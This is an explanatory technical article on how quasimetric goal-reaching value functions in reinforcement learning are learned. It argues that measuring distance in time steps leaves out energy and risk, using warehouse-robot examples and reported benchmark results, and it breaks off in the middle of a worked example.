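# Path costs in quasimetric goal-reaching value functions and the trade-off between speed and safety

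## What does a goal-reaching agent learn before anyone gives it a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated walker, learns from experience which actions lead to good results. Usually a programmer writes a reward, a number that scores each moment of the agent's behaviour on one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning needs no hand-written reward. The agent trains on many goals at once, often from recorded experience alone, and learns to get from any situation to any other. A user picks the goal afterwards. Many of these methods also produce an estimate of how far each situation is from every other. Someone has to decide before the user picks a goal whether "far" means slow, expensive or dangerous to reach, and they have nearly always chosen to measure time.

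### States, actions and goals

A warehouse robot's *state* is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next, including its position, heading, speed and joint angles. An *action* is one command to its motors. A *transition* is the change of state that follows over one time step. Some transitions are certain and some involve chance, as when a wheel may slip on wet concrete.

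A *policy* is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. An ordinary policy does one job, such as driving a robot to its charger. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal state as input, so the same policy can drive the robot to the charger or to the loading dock.

The idea is more than thirty years old, and speed was part of the definition almost from the start. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change from one moment to the next, and found that it beat Q-learning, a standard method, in a simulated world with some randomness. A 1996 survey of the field, under the heading *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, describes the aim of a related algorithm of hers as reaching a particular state as quickly as possible.

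### Training on every goal at once

*Reward-free pretraining* is training on experience of an environment before any user has specified a task or a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides it into two phases. The agent first explores the environment and collects trajectories (sequences of states and actions) without any information about rewards. It then loses access to the environment and has to compute near-optimal policies for the reward functions it is given. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) uses a looser version, in which the agent may gather more experience once it has a task, but far less than it gathered before.

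Goal-reaching is one way to train an agent in the first phase, before anyone gives it a task. The argument for it rests on an analogy with language models, which acquire broad abilities by learning to predict the next token of text and are then adapted to everyday tasks. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) proposes goal-reaching as the counterpart for agents. It is a benchmark of 85 datasets of recorded behaviour, from simulated robots in mazes to robot arms moving blocks, and its stated aim is to learn to reach any state from any other state in the data in the fewest steps. This training needs no labels, since every recorded state can serve as a goal. It is hard because the agent needs varied skills and must combine pieces of experience. For example, if the log holds a trip from the dock to the charger and another from the charger to the shelf, the agent should be able to get from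 the dock to the shelf even though no one recorded that trip. The longest mazes for the simulated humanoid take about 3,000 steps. *Planning as Descent* (2025) states the same aim in nearly the same words, so the field still uses this as a working definition.

A policy trained to reach goals in the fewest steps is already tuned for speed before anyone gives it a task. Park and colleagues describe this objective as one that requires no domain knowledge, which is right in the sense that any log has time steps in it, whereas energy needs a meter and wear is hard to measure at all. But minimizing steps is still a preference, and the benchmark's scoring does not correct for it. The score is the share of attempts that reach the goal, over five test goals per task, so a robot that arrives with a hot motor and a flat battery scores as well as one that arrives with neither.

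In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a single policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, without a task reward, using a simulator and unlabelled recordings of human motion. A user can then prompt the policy with a pose to reach, a motion to follow or a reward to maximise, and the robot acts on it without retraining. BFM-Zero illustrates the purpose of reward-free pretraining, although it does not learn the kind of distance discussed in the following sections. During pretraining, Li and colleagues also penalised behaviour that might break the robot, such as driving a joint to its limit. They chose the weight of those penalties, so they, rather than the eventual user, decided how cautious the robot should be.

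### Cost as distance

The *step cost* is a non-negative number assigned to each transition. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, use the usual step cost of 1 until the agent is at the goal and 0 afterward. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, let it vary between transitions in their definitions but keep it constant in their experiments.

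The *cost-to-go* from a state s to a goal g, written d(s, g), is the sum of the step costs along the lowest-cost path. Reinforcement learning more often uses the value of a state, which is the total reward to come. When each reward is the negative of a step's cost, the best achievable value is −d(s, g). *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a five-by-five grid with the goal in the middle, where the agent moves one square at a time up, down, left or right. If every step costs 1, the cost-to-go from a corner is 4. The cost-to-go is then called a *time distance* because it counts steps.

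Many methods encode the same preference for speed through a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of arriving once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 10 steps is worth about 0.90 and arriving after 20 steps about 0.82. When outcomes depend on chance, the exact way arrival is valued can change which behaviour is best. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, distinguish three common meanings of "reaching a goal": being there as much as possible from now on, being there at one exact moment, and getting there at some point before a deadline. They prove that the best policies for the three can differ in the same environment. Their example is an agent that can cross a river either by jumping, which rarely works, or by walking round to a bridge,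 which is slower. They conclude that pretraining should use the criterion that will apply when the agent is put to use. For a user who also cares about the battery, the mismatch is, if anything, larger, because all three criteria concern only whether and when the agent arrives.

The cost-to-go behaves like a distance with one of the usual rules missing. Mathematicians call such a thing a *quasimetric*: a function d that gives a non-negative number for every ordered pair of points, gives 0 from any point to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality,

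d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every s, w and g.

An ordinary distance, or metric, must also be the same in both directions. (Archer and colleagues add that two different states may not be at distance 0. That holds automatically when every step costs something, but a free transition would break it.)

The triangle inequality holds because a trip with a stop along the way is still one of the possible trips. Suppose the robot's quickest trip from the dock to the charger takes 6 steps and its quickest from the charger to the shelf takes 7. It can then get from the dock to the shelf in 13 steps by way of the charger, so the quickest trip takes at most 13. Wang and colleagues argue that the plans from s to g that pass through an intermediate goal w, called a *waypoint*, are a subset of all plans from s to g, so the best of them cannot beat the best overall. Archer and colleagues argue by contradiction.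 If the two legs together cost less than the supposedly lowest-cost direct trip, joining them would give a lower-cost trip, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on d being the best cost. A half-trained policy might take 15 steps when its goal is the shelf, even though it manages the two legs in 6 and 7, and Wang and colleagues note that the costs of an arbitrary policy need not form a quasimetric. The argument doesn't require each step to cost 1. It also holds for energy instead of time, so long as costs add up along the way and the cost of the second leg does not depend on how the robot travelled the first. Wang and colleagues also prove a converse, that any quasimetric on a set of states is the optimal cost-to-go of some environment with some step costs. The geometry therefore doesn't depend on what the cost measures, though people have used it to measure time.

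### Why the way back can cost more

The distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back. *Classification in asymmetric spaces via sample compression* (Gottlieb and Ozeri, 2019) gives the example of a hill, which takes longer to march up than down. *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) notes that wind and one-way streets have the same effect. If a robot needs 12 steps to climb a ramp and 3 to slide down it, then d(bottom, top) = 12 and d(top, bottom) = 3.

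In the extreme case, the agent cannot return at all. If a robot can fall over but cannot get up, the cost of reaching the floor is small, but the cost of getting from the floor to any other state is infinite. Strictly speaking, a quasimetric takes only finite values, so *Progress-JEPA* (2026) calls the cost a quasimetric among states that can reach one another, and an extended quasimetric when unreachable pairs are included and assigned infinity.

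Wang and colleagues tested how much the asymmetry matters on MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a car has to get to the top of a hill. They ran their training procedure once with a quasimetric and once with a symmetrical distance, which ignores direction. Both versions scored about 96 out of 100 for reaching the top, but over nine varied goals the quasimetric scored 86 and the symmetrical distance 73.

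A time distance also reflects much about how the agent's body can move. Yamada and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can turn and can drive forwards or backwards but cannot move sideways. To shift sideways, it must turn, drive forwards, turn back and reverse. If each of these four moves lasts 0.1 units of time, the vehicle ends up 0.01 units of length to one side after 0.4 units of time. It can drive the same distance straight ahead in a fortieth of that time. Two spots that look equally near on a floor plan can therefore correctly lie at very different time distances. A learned time distance can be an excellent account of what the agent is able to do, but it measures everything in time alone.

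### Three routes from the dock to the shelf

Suppose the warehouse robot has to go from the dock to a particular shelf by one of three routes. Route A is short but crosses a steep ramp, so half of its steps have a high path cost. Route B is longer and goes around the ramp. Route C is the longest, and the robot takes it at an easy pace over smooth, level floor. On any route, the robot might have a fall that ends the trip. *Risk* here means the probability that such a failure prevents the robot from ever reaching the goal.

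| Route | Time steps | Energy per step | Total energy | Risk of a fall that ends the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 for five steps, then 5 for five steps on the ramp | 30 | 4% |
| B | 14 | 1 | 14 | 1% |
| C | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.1% |

The steps and energy are for a trip that the robot completes. Experimenters often report results the same way. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026), for instance, reports success, collisions, completion time and energy separately, and averages time and energy over successful runs only.

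The time distance from the dock to the shelf is 10, the length of a trip on which nothing goes wrong. It doesn't reflect the 30 units of energy, the 4% risk, or the existence of routes B and C. Strictly, the average number of steps until arrival is infinite for all three routes, because the robot might fall on any of them and never arrive. Archer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the best policy always reaches the goal eventually, and Wang and colleagues derive their learning method for deterministic environments.

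Now a user comes along who wants the robot at the same shelf but is in no rush, or has a weak battery to nurse, or is sending it with a tray of glassware. To say how much time the saving is worth, the user needs an *exchange rate*, λ: the number of time steps they would give up to save one unit of energy. (Wear or any other cost that adds up along the way can have a rate of its own.) The price of a trip is then

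time steps + λ × energy,

which makes route A cost 10 + 30λ, route B 14 + 14λ and route C 20 + 12λ. Going from A to B takes 4 more steps and saves 16 units of energy, so it pays as soon as λ is above 0.25. Going on from B to C takes 6 more steps to save only 2 units, and on grounds of energy alone that is worth it only for someone whose λ is above 3. The risk of a fall does not enter this sum at all. A user with glassware on board might well choose C at a much lower λ.

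Airlines have used a similar number, the cost index, for decades. As Airbus describes it, the cost index weighs the hourly cost of operating an aircraft against the cost of the extra fuel burned by flying faster, so as to make the whole trip as cheap as possible. It is a ratio of time cost to fuel cost, so raising it favors speed, whereas raising λ favors saving energy. But the crew enter the cost index into the flight computer for each flight, rather than the manufacturer fixing it when the aircraft is built.

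A goal-conditioned policy has no input for trading speed against safety. It takes only a state and a goal, and "the shelf" is the same goal whether or not the user is in a hurry. Asking for gentler motion along the same route doesn't help either. Speed is part of the state, so driving slowly down the same corridor is a different path through state space, and it is longer when distance is measured in time.

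## How are distances learned, and where does the cost enter?

A robot's log contains thousands of single steps but very few complete trips between the places a user might name. To estimate the cost-to-go between arbitrary states, a learning method therefore has to combine short distances into long ones. Wang and colleagues designed Quasimetric RL (QRL) to do this with the triangle inequality, and most later methods for learning such distances either extend QRL or are compared with it. QRL is also simple enough that we can identify the exact term where the step cost enters.

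### A network that can only output quasimetrics

An ordinary neural network trained to output d(s, g) can break the triangle inequality. QRL uses a network whose structure prevents this. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, and a fixed formula computes the distance from two such lists. The formula gives a quasimetric whatever the encoder's weights are.

The simplest such formula assigns one number x to each state and sets the distance from s to g to max(0, x(g) − x(s)). The distance is therefore the increase in x from s to g, or zero if x decreases. Going through a waypoint can't reduce the total increase needed to reach g, so the formula always satisfies the triangle inequality.

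*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two designs in common use. The Interval Quasimetric Embedding (IQE), which QRL uses, represents each state as many numbers. Each number gives an interval from the start's value up to the goal's, or no interval if the goal's value is lower. The distance is the total length the intervals cover. The Metric Residual Network (MRN) adds a symmetrical distance to a directional term like the one above. Either design can approximate any quasimetric if it is large enough, and neither formula includes time or energy.

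### Pushing states apart

QRL trains the network to do the following:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over sampled pairs of states,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ c(s, s′) for every recorded transition from s to s′,

where c(s, s′) is the step cost. It may seem odd to look for the lowest cost by making distances as large as possible. Wang and colleagues explain it with chains. Suppose several chains join two objects, and someone pulls the objects apart until one chain goes taut. The gap between the objects is then the length of the shortest chain. In QRL each link is a transition, the link's length is its step cost, and a chain is a path from s to g. The constraint keeps the links from stretching, and the triangle inequality keeps the gap from exceeding the length of any chain.

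A network cannot satisfy millions of constraints exactly, so QRL lets the average squared overshoot reach ε², with ε = 0.25 in the experiments. It enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on overshooting. (Papers usually write it λ, but that letter already stands for the exchange rate, so call it μ.) Training adjusts the network to minimise

−(average distance) + μ × (average squared overshoot − ε²),

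and meanwhile raises μ when the overshoot is above the limit and lowers it when the overshoot is below. Take a single transition of cost 1 with nothing else pulling on it. The push outward has strength 1 and the penalty is μ(d − 1)², so the two balance at d = 1 + 1/(2μ). Once μ has climbed to 2, the overshoot is 0.25, which is exactly the limit, and training settles.

Wang and colleagues also weaken the push on pairs that are already far apart, because otherwise the network's weights keep growing and μ has to keep adjusting to them. With their settings, the push has almost full strength near distance 0, half strength at 500 and less than a hundredth at 1,000. Like ε, these settings suit distances counted in steps, so someone who switched to joules would have to choose them again.

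### A graph with three states

Suppose the warehouse robot has only three states: the dock, the charger and the shelf. The log contains four transitions: dock to charger, charger to shelf, dock to shelf over the ramp, and shelf to dock. Each takes one time step. Crossing the ramp uses 5 units of energy, and each of the other transitions uses 1.

If every step costs 1, the four constraints limit four of the distances to at most 1. No transition leads directly from the charger to the dock, but the triangle inequality through the shelf limits that distance to at most 1 + 1 = 2. In the same way, the distance from the shelf to the charger, through the dock, is at most 2. Pushing the states apart raises every distance to its limit. The last column shows the results of the same calculation with energy as the step cost.

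| From | To | Distance when each step costs 1 | Distance when the cost is energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Charger | 1 | 1 |
| Charger | Shelf | 1 | 1 |
| Dock | Shelf | 1 | 2 |
| Shelf | Dock | 1 | 1 |
| Charger | Dock | 2 | 2 |
| Shelf | Charger | 2 | 2 |

Only the distance from dock to shelf has changed. It is now 2, the most that the route through the charger allows, although the ramp's own constraint would allow 5.

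The constraint has to be an inequality for this to work. Wang and colleagues mention that when every transition costs the same, one can instead require d(s, s′) to equal that cost, and that in their experience this makes little difference. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) states QRL's rule in this form, as d(s, s′) = 1 for an observed transition. The equality is safe when costs are equal, since no detour can cost less than a single step. With energy costs, it would require the distance from dock to shelf to be 5 while the other transitions limit it to at most 2, and no quasimetric can satisfy both. A program that uses the equality could therefore fail when given real energy costs, even though the underlying theory allows them.

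### What the theorems guarantee

The *value–quasimetric equivalence theorem* states that the quasimetrics on a set of states are exactly the optimal cost-to-go functions of goal-reaching problems on that set. Every optimal cost-to-go function is a quasimetric because it satisfies the triangle inequality. To prove the converse, Wang and colleagues take any quasimetric d and construct an environment in which the agent can jump from any state s to any other state s′ in one action, at a cost of d(s, s′). The triangle inequality ensures that no series of jumps costs less than the direct one, so the optimal cost-to-go is d.

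The theorem applies only to optimal costs. The costs of an imperfect policy need not form a quasimetric, so a network restricted to quasimetrics may be unable to represent them. This is a problem for standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which go through many imperfect policies before reaching a good one. QRL avoids this problem by learning the optimal distance directly.

By the *recovery theorem*, the learned distance equals the optimal cost-to-go for essentially every sampled pair if the environment is deterministic, the maximisation ranges over all quasimetrics, the constraint holds for every transition, and the sampled states and goals cover the space. The proof reuses the chain argument. No permitted distance can exceed the cost of the best path, and the true cost-to-go is itself permitted, so any smaller distance would have a lower average.

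Both conditions about the world matter in practice. If outcomes involve chance, the constraint treats a lucky transition as one the agent can repeat at will. If the log lacks a transition, the learned distance may be too long, and the distance between two states with no recorded path between them has no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version for networks that approximate quasimetrics and overshoot each constraint by up to ε. With high probability, the learned distance is then close to 1 + ε times the true one. Scaling every distance by the same factor doesn't change which route has the lowest cost. But this factor depends on each step costing at least 1, because the tolerance applies to each transition. A path of n steps and total cost C can therefore stretch to C + εn, which equals (1 + ε)n when each step costs 1. When the cost is energy, the tolerance can add up to ε per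 step regardless of how much energy the step uses, which acts as a penalty on time.

The two longer of the robot's three routes to the shelf show the effect. Route B takes 14 steps and 14 units of energy, and route C takes 20 steps and 12 units. If every transition uses its full tolerance of 0.25, B's total rises to 17.5 and C's to 17, so C's advantage shrinks from 2 units to half a unit. With a tolerance above one third, B would have the lower total. If someone knows to measure energy in smaller units, each step takes more units and the error becomes negligible.

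### Where the step cost enters

The cost enters the learned distance only through the right-hand side of the local constraint. The network and the outward push are the same whether c(s, s′) is time, energy, or time plus λ times energy. Someone who has recorded each transition's energy and knows λ could use the combined cost in the constraint and, under the same assumptions, learn the right distance for that λ.

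They would have to do it before training, though, because a learned distance contains only the totals for the best routes, not the separate quantities that were added up. A user who wants a different λ has to change the constraints and retrain, unless the network took λ as an input from the start.

QRL is also limited because its definitions attach the cost to a pair of states, not to an action. Suppose the robot can roll from one spot to the next with its brakes released, using 1 unit of energy, or with its brakes dragging and its motor working harder, using 5. If the state includes neither battery charge nor temperature, both actions end in the same state. The logged transitions then impose the constraints d(s, s′) ≤ 1 and d(s, s′) ≤ 5, and the first makes the second redundant. The bound of 1 correctly reflects the lowest possible cost, but it gives the robot no reason to release its brakes.

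QRL chooses actions in a separate stage. It learns a model that predicts the next state, then trains a policy to pick the action whose predicted next state is closest to the goal. The full cost of an action is its step cost plus the distance from the next state to the goal. Wang and colleagues leave out the step cost because in their experiments it is the same for every action and so cannot affect the choice. They note that the model could also learn to predict the step cost.

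When step costs measure energy, leaving them out of the choice of action produces the wrong behaviour even though the learned distance is correct. At the dock, one action takes the ramp straight to the shelf, where the remaining distance is 0, and the other leads to the charger, where the remaining distance is 1. A policy that compares only these remaining distances takes the ramp and uses 5 units of energy, although the correct distance from the dock to the shelf is 2. Adding the step costs gives 5 + 0 for the ramp and 1 + 1 for the charger, so the robot goes by way of the charger. An engineer who wants to save energy therefore has to include energy costs in both the constraint and the choice of action.

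### From single steps to slopes

*Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) replaces QRL's constraint on transitions with a constraint on how steeply the distance changes from place to place. Its derivation starts from a general cost and ends with a unit cost, so it shows what that simplification removes.

Let c(s, a) be the *running cost*, the price per unit of time of taking action a in state s, and let f(s, a) be the resulting velocity of the state. Over a short time Δt, the best cost-to-go satisfies

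d(s, g) = min over a of [c(s, a)Δt + d(s + f(s, a)Δt, g)].

For small Δt, the last term is approximately d(s, g) + ∇d(s, g)·f(s, a)Δt, where the gradient ∇d is the slope of the distance as the starting state changes. Subtracting d(s, g) from both sides and dividing by Δt gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*:

min over a of [c(s, a) + ∇d(s, g)·f(s, a)] = 0.

When the agent acts optimally, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the agent incurs cost. So far, c can be any non-negative cost, including one that depends on the action.

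Giammarino and Qureshi then assume that the running cost is 1 everywhere except at the goal and that it doesn't depend on the action. They also assume that the agent can move in every direction at any speed up to 1, so f(s, a) = a with ‖a‖ ≤ 1. The best action is then to head straight down the slope at full speed, which makes ∇d·a equal to −‖∇d‖, and the equation reduces to

‖∇d(s, g)‖ = 1.

This is the *Eikonal equation*, under which each unit of length adds one unit of time. Eikonal-constrained QRL keeps the outward push and penalises any slope that differs from 1.

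If the cost varied only with place, the reduction would still work. The equation would become ‖∇d‖ = c(s), so d would be steeper where the cost is higher, and the training procedure would hardly change. A cost that depended on the action would be harder to accommodate. Suppose moving at speed v uses v² units of energy per unit of time, and the exchange rate between energy and time is λ = 4. Each unit of length then costs (1 + 4v²)/v, which is 5 at full speed (v = 1) and 4 at half speed (v = 1/2), so the best agent moves at half speed. With the unit cost, full speed is always best.

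The new constraint needs only sampled states and goals, not recorded transitions. Giammarino and Qureshi count this as a benefit, since one can sample positions directly from a map. But the constraint also can't use an energy reading attached to a transition, so accounting for energy would require a cost for each place on the map.

Real bodies do not move equally well in all directions. Yamada and colleagues address this in their method, ReQRL, by considering everywhere the agent could get to within a short time τ. Far from the goal, the best cost-to-go satisfies

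d(s, g) = τ + min over reachable states s′ of d(s′, g).

ReQRL approximates the change in d by its slope and requires that the largest fall in distance the agent can achieve within τ equals τ. If the agent can move at unit speed in every direction, the reachable states form a ball of radius τ and the condition is again the Eikonal equation. For agents that can't move this way, Yamada and colleagues fit a linear model of their motion to the log and run it forward, by 12 steps for a simulated ant and 48 for a simulated humanoid. A separate condition at the walls discourages slopes that make moving into a wall count as progress.

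ReQRL describes how bodies move more accurately, but the only cost it measures is still time. The τ is outside the minimum because every τ-second sequence of commands has the same cost, τ. If the cost were energy, two sequences could reach the same state using different amounts, and the method would need the least energy required to reach each state as well as the set of reachable states. In the maze experiments, both ReQRL and the hierarchical version of Eikonal-constrained QRL compute their quasimetric from the agent's position on the floor plan. A network with only that input could learn that a ramp has a high cost, but not that running has a higher cost than walking.

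### Learning from several steps at once

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the outward push. Their method takes a recorded state s, the action a that followed, and a waypoint w that the agent reached k steps later. It then adjusts the distance so that, leaving chance aside,

d((s, a), g) ≈ k × (−log γ) + d(w, g),

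where γ is the discount factor. Every step therefore costs −log γ. With their γ of 0.995 that is about 0.005, and a trip of 4,000 steps comes to about 20. The units are unusual, but the quantity is still a count of steps.

The left-hand side is a distance from a state-action pair, so this network could in principle assign different costs to two actions that lead to the same state. QRL cannot do this because its distance is between states. Zheng and colleagues, however, give every action the same cost.

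*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses the triangle inequality without a quasimetric network. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly cuts a recorded trip in half until only single steps remain, gives each step a value of γ, and multiplies these values together to get the values of progressively longer stretches. A second training objective combines pieces of different trips to find shorter routes. The resulting distance is, by definition, the minimum number of steps. Here too, the cost enters only through the value of a single step, which is again a constant.

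### Rewards that vary from step to step

*Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024) comes closest to an exception. A *dense reward* gives the agent feedback at every step, such as a reward for getting nearer to the goal, instead of the same −1 until it arrives. Earlier experiments had found that dense rewards made goal-reaching agents worse. Valieva and Banerjee prove that the optimal values still obey the triangle inequality if the extra reward takes a form called *potential-based shaping*.

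The designer assigns each state a potential φ, a guess at its value for the current goal, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The condition for the triangle inequality is that φ never falls below the true optimal value, which means the guess must never overestimate the cost of reaching the goal.

Shaping changes the rewards for individual steps but not the agent's preferences. With γ = 1, the shaping terms along any route add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. If φ is −8 at the dock and 0 at the shelf, the robot's three routes, which take 10, 14 and 20 steps, have shaped costs of 2, 6 and 12. Each cost falls by 8, so the fastest route still has the lowest cost by the same margin. This kind of shaping can make the time distance easier to learn, but it can't make that distance account for energy use.

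Valieva and Banerjee trained an MRN with and without shaping on 12 simulated tasks for robot arms and hands, using five runs of each. Shaping improved learning by a statistically significant amount in 4 tasks and did not significantly worsen it in any. They used a deliberately crude potential, based on the angle between the current position and the goal, so a better one might help more.

### Results on deterministic tasks

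Wang and colleagues' 2023 tests of QRL on MountainCar, a hill-climbing task, help separate the effect of the network from that of the training objective. They divided the car's position and speed into a grid of 160 by 160 states and trained on about 200,000 transitions from a car that acted at random. Over nine goals, QRL scored 86 out of 100, while Q-learning scored 22 with an ordinary network. Q-learning with a quasimetric network also scored 86, so the network accounts for nearly all of the gain on this task, and QRL's objective mostly made learning faster. The objective mattered more with simulated robot arms, where a standard algorithm with a quasimetric network did much worse than QRL.

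A planner using the exact shortest paths through the recorded transitions scored only 76 on the nine goals. QRL scored higher with the same data, presumably because its network filled in some transitions missing from the log.

QRL does worse than newer methods on harder tasks. The table gives the success rates (%) that Yamada and colleagues report for mazes from the OGBench benchmark. EikHiQRL is the hierarchical version of Eikonal-constrained QRL. GAS and OTA are recent competitors that don't use quasimetric networks. GAS plans over a graph of states, and OTA learns values over longer blocks of time. "Navigate" data contain long trips, "stitch" data contain only short trips that the agent must combine, and "explore" data contain noisy wandering.

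| Maze and data | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL | GAS | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, navigate | 73 | 71 | 91 | 86 | 83 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | 0 | 56 | 77 | 47 | 35 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 41 | 67 | 72 | 3 |
| Ant, large, explore | 0 | 9 | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Humanoid, large, stitch | 3 | 63 | 89 | 82 | 56 |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 1 | 80 | 86 | 86 | 95 |

The method with the cleanest theorem performs well when the agent is a point but fails almost completely when it is a humanoid. The likely reason, according to Giammarino and Qureshi, is that the approximation error of quasimetric networks grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. EikHiQRL and ReQRL both avoid this problem in mazes by applying the quasimetric only to position and using a separate, conventionally trained policy to control the legs. With this split, quasimetric methods perform about as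 well as the best alternatives overall, better on some mazes and worse on others.

Quasimetric methods lag most clearly in tasks where a robot handles objects. On a task with a single cube, Giammarino and Qureshi report scores of 12% for EikHiQRL and 11% for QRL, against 31% for HIQL, a hierarchical method with an ordinary network. They suggest that contact causes the difficulty, because the cost-to-go changes abruptly when a gripper touches or loses an object, while the Eikonal constraint assumes that it changes smoothly. On a more varied scene with several kinds of object, though, EikHiQRL scored 55% and HIQL 52%.

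Zheng and colleagues' multistep method did better with objects. Over a mixture of mazes and manipulation tasks it averaged 36%, against 19% for HIQL and 10% for QRL. The QRL figure may be unreliable, because QRL's results are identical down to the error margins on three quite different tasks, as are those of two other methods, which looks like a copying mistake. HIQL was still well ahead on several manipulation tasks with camera images as input, including a visual puzzle where it scored 60% against the multistep method's 18%. On a real robot arm, the multistep method moved four objects in sequence in 2 of 15 attempts, and the three methods it was compared with never succeeded.

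QRL does even worse on very long tasks. Jeon and Lee tested five of them, and QRL averaged 1%, against 64% for DCRL and 55% for SHARSA, the best earlier method and a hierarchical one. SHARSA beat DCRL on both tasks with stacks of cubes, by 74% to 37% on the easier one. Jeon and Lee point out that the cube tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze in which DCRL does best, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

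The MountainCar scores depend on how quickly the car arrives, and the other results only count successes, so none of them measures energy or wear. The closest measure of wear is the share of time steps the agent spends touching a wall, which two of the papers report. In the giant point maze with navigate data, Giammarino and Qureshi found that QRL reached 69% of its goals and touched a wall 60% of the time, while Eikonal-constrained QRL reached 82% and touched a wall 18% of the time. In the giant ant maze, Yamada and colleagues measured wall contact of 14% for QRL and 4% for ReQRL. These figures are comparable only within each paper, because one paper reports 25% for QRL in the medium ant maze and the other reports 5% for the same maze. None of these methods penalizes touching a wall. The newer ones touch walls less because they estimate the fastest route more accurately, and a perfectly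 learned time distance would still favour scraping along a wall where that is fastest.

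## What does a distance in time steps leave out, and when does that matter?

Even a perfectly learned time distance contains no information about energy, so more data or a bigger network won't help. How much this matters depends on what the user cares about. In many machines, the fastest route can waste only a limited amount of energy, but there is no similar limit on its risk.

### Two buildings, one set of distances

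Two hypothetical warehouses have the same floor plan. In each, a robot can get from the dock to the shelf by a 10-step corridor or a 14-step one. In the first warehouse, both corridors are level and every step uses 1 unit of energy, so the trips use 10 and 14 units. In the second, the short corridor crosses a steep ramp, so the short trip uses 30 units, while the long one still uses 14.

The same moves are possible in both buildings, and each takes one time step, so the time distance between any two places is the same in both. But to get from the dock to the shelf with the least energy, the robot should take the short corridor in the first building, which uses 10 units, and the long corridor in the second, which uses 14.

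No rule, however complicated, can correctly convert time distances into energy distances for both buildings, even if it uses the whole table of time distances between all pairs of states. The table is the same for both buildings, so the rule must return the same answer for both, but the correct answers are 10 and 14. The error can be arbitrarily large, because covering the second building's floors in thick carpet would raise its energy distances without changing its time distances, as long as the robot can keep up its speed.

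Training runs into the same wall: with every step priced at 1, the two buildings pose exactly the same training problem.

Time labels from demonstrations can slightly reflect other costs. *Progress-JEPA* uses the length of a demonstrated path to approximate the true shortest distance. If the demonstrator slowed down for the ramp, the ramp will look long. But the label is a single number, and a long level corridor could have the same one.

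The proof concerns only the distance, and the information about energy may well survive elsewhere. Logs often include motor currents, or at least speeds, from which an engineer can calculate the energy later. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, recorded the battery charge and motion of a Hyundai IONIQ 5 and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the car's consumption from speed and acceleration with a mean error of about 1%. Zöllner, Schuricht and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-analytical Approach to Trajectory Optimization for Stacker Cranes Regarding Energy Saving*, used a similar function for warehouse cranes, including losses in the gears, motor and inverter, and compared it with measurements on a real motor. A learned model of the dynamics can also help, because an engineer who knows the mass can calculate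 force from acceleration. But if someone keeps only the learned distance and deletes the log, the energy can no longer be recovered.

One way to make a time distance account for energy is to include the battery's charge in the state. The two buildings then have different graphs of steps. A robot that leaves the dock with 100 units can reach the shelf with 90 left in the first building but with at most 86 left in the second, so the distance to "at the shelf with 90 left" is finite in the first and infinite in the second. The drawback is that "the shelf" becomes a separate goal for every level of charge, and the log has to cover all of these goals.

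### Why two distances do not add up

If the time distance lacks energy, an obvious repair is to learn a second distance with energy as the step cost and add the two. A user with exchange rate λ would then compute

time distance + λ × energy distance.

Adding the time distance to the energy distance doesn't work, because the two can come from different routes. Of the three routes from the dock to the shelf, A takes 10 steps and 30 units of energy, B takes 14 and 14, and C takes 20 and 12. The time distance is 10, from A, and the energy distance is 12, from C, so at λ = 1 the sum is 22. But the actual totals for the three routes are 40, 28 and 32.

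The sum is a lower bound on the true path cost, because any route takes at least as many steps as the fastest one and at least as much energy as the most efficient one. The two are equal only when a single route is both the fastest and the most efficient, in which case there is no trade-off between time and energy.

A distance can be wrong in size and still rank the moves correctly, so a robot might still be able to use the sum to choose its moves. Suppose the robot can turn around anywhere and retrace its steps using the same amount of energy. At each point, it picks the move with the lowest total of the energy used by that step and the two remaining distances.

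At the dock, the first step along A scores 24: 2 for the step, 9 for the remaining time distance if the robot continues along A, and 13 for the remaining energy distance if it returns to the dock and takes C. The robot can't do both. The first step along C also scores 24 and the first step along B scores 26, so the robot rejects B, although B has the lowest total cost. If it sets off along C, then after one step going back scores 23.6 and going on scores 24.4, so it turns round. If it sets off along A, it turns back at the foot of the ramp, where climbing scores 30 and retreating scores 24, so it never reaches the shelf by either route.

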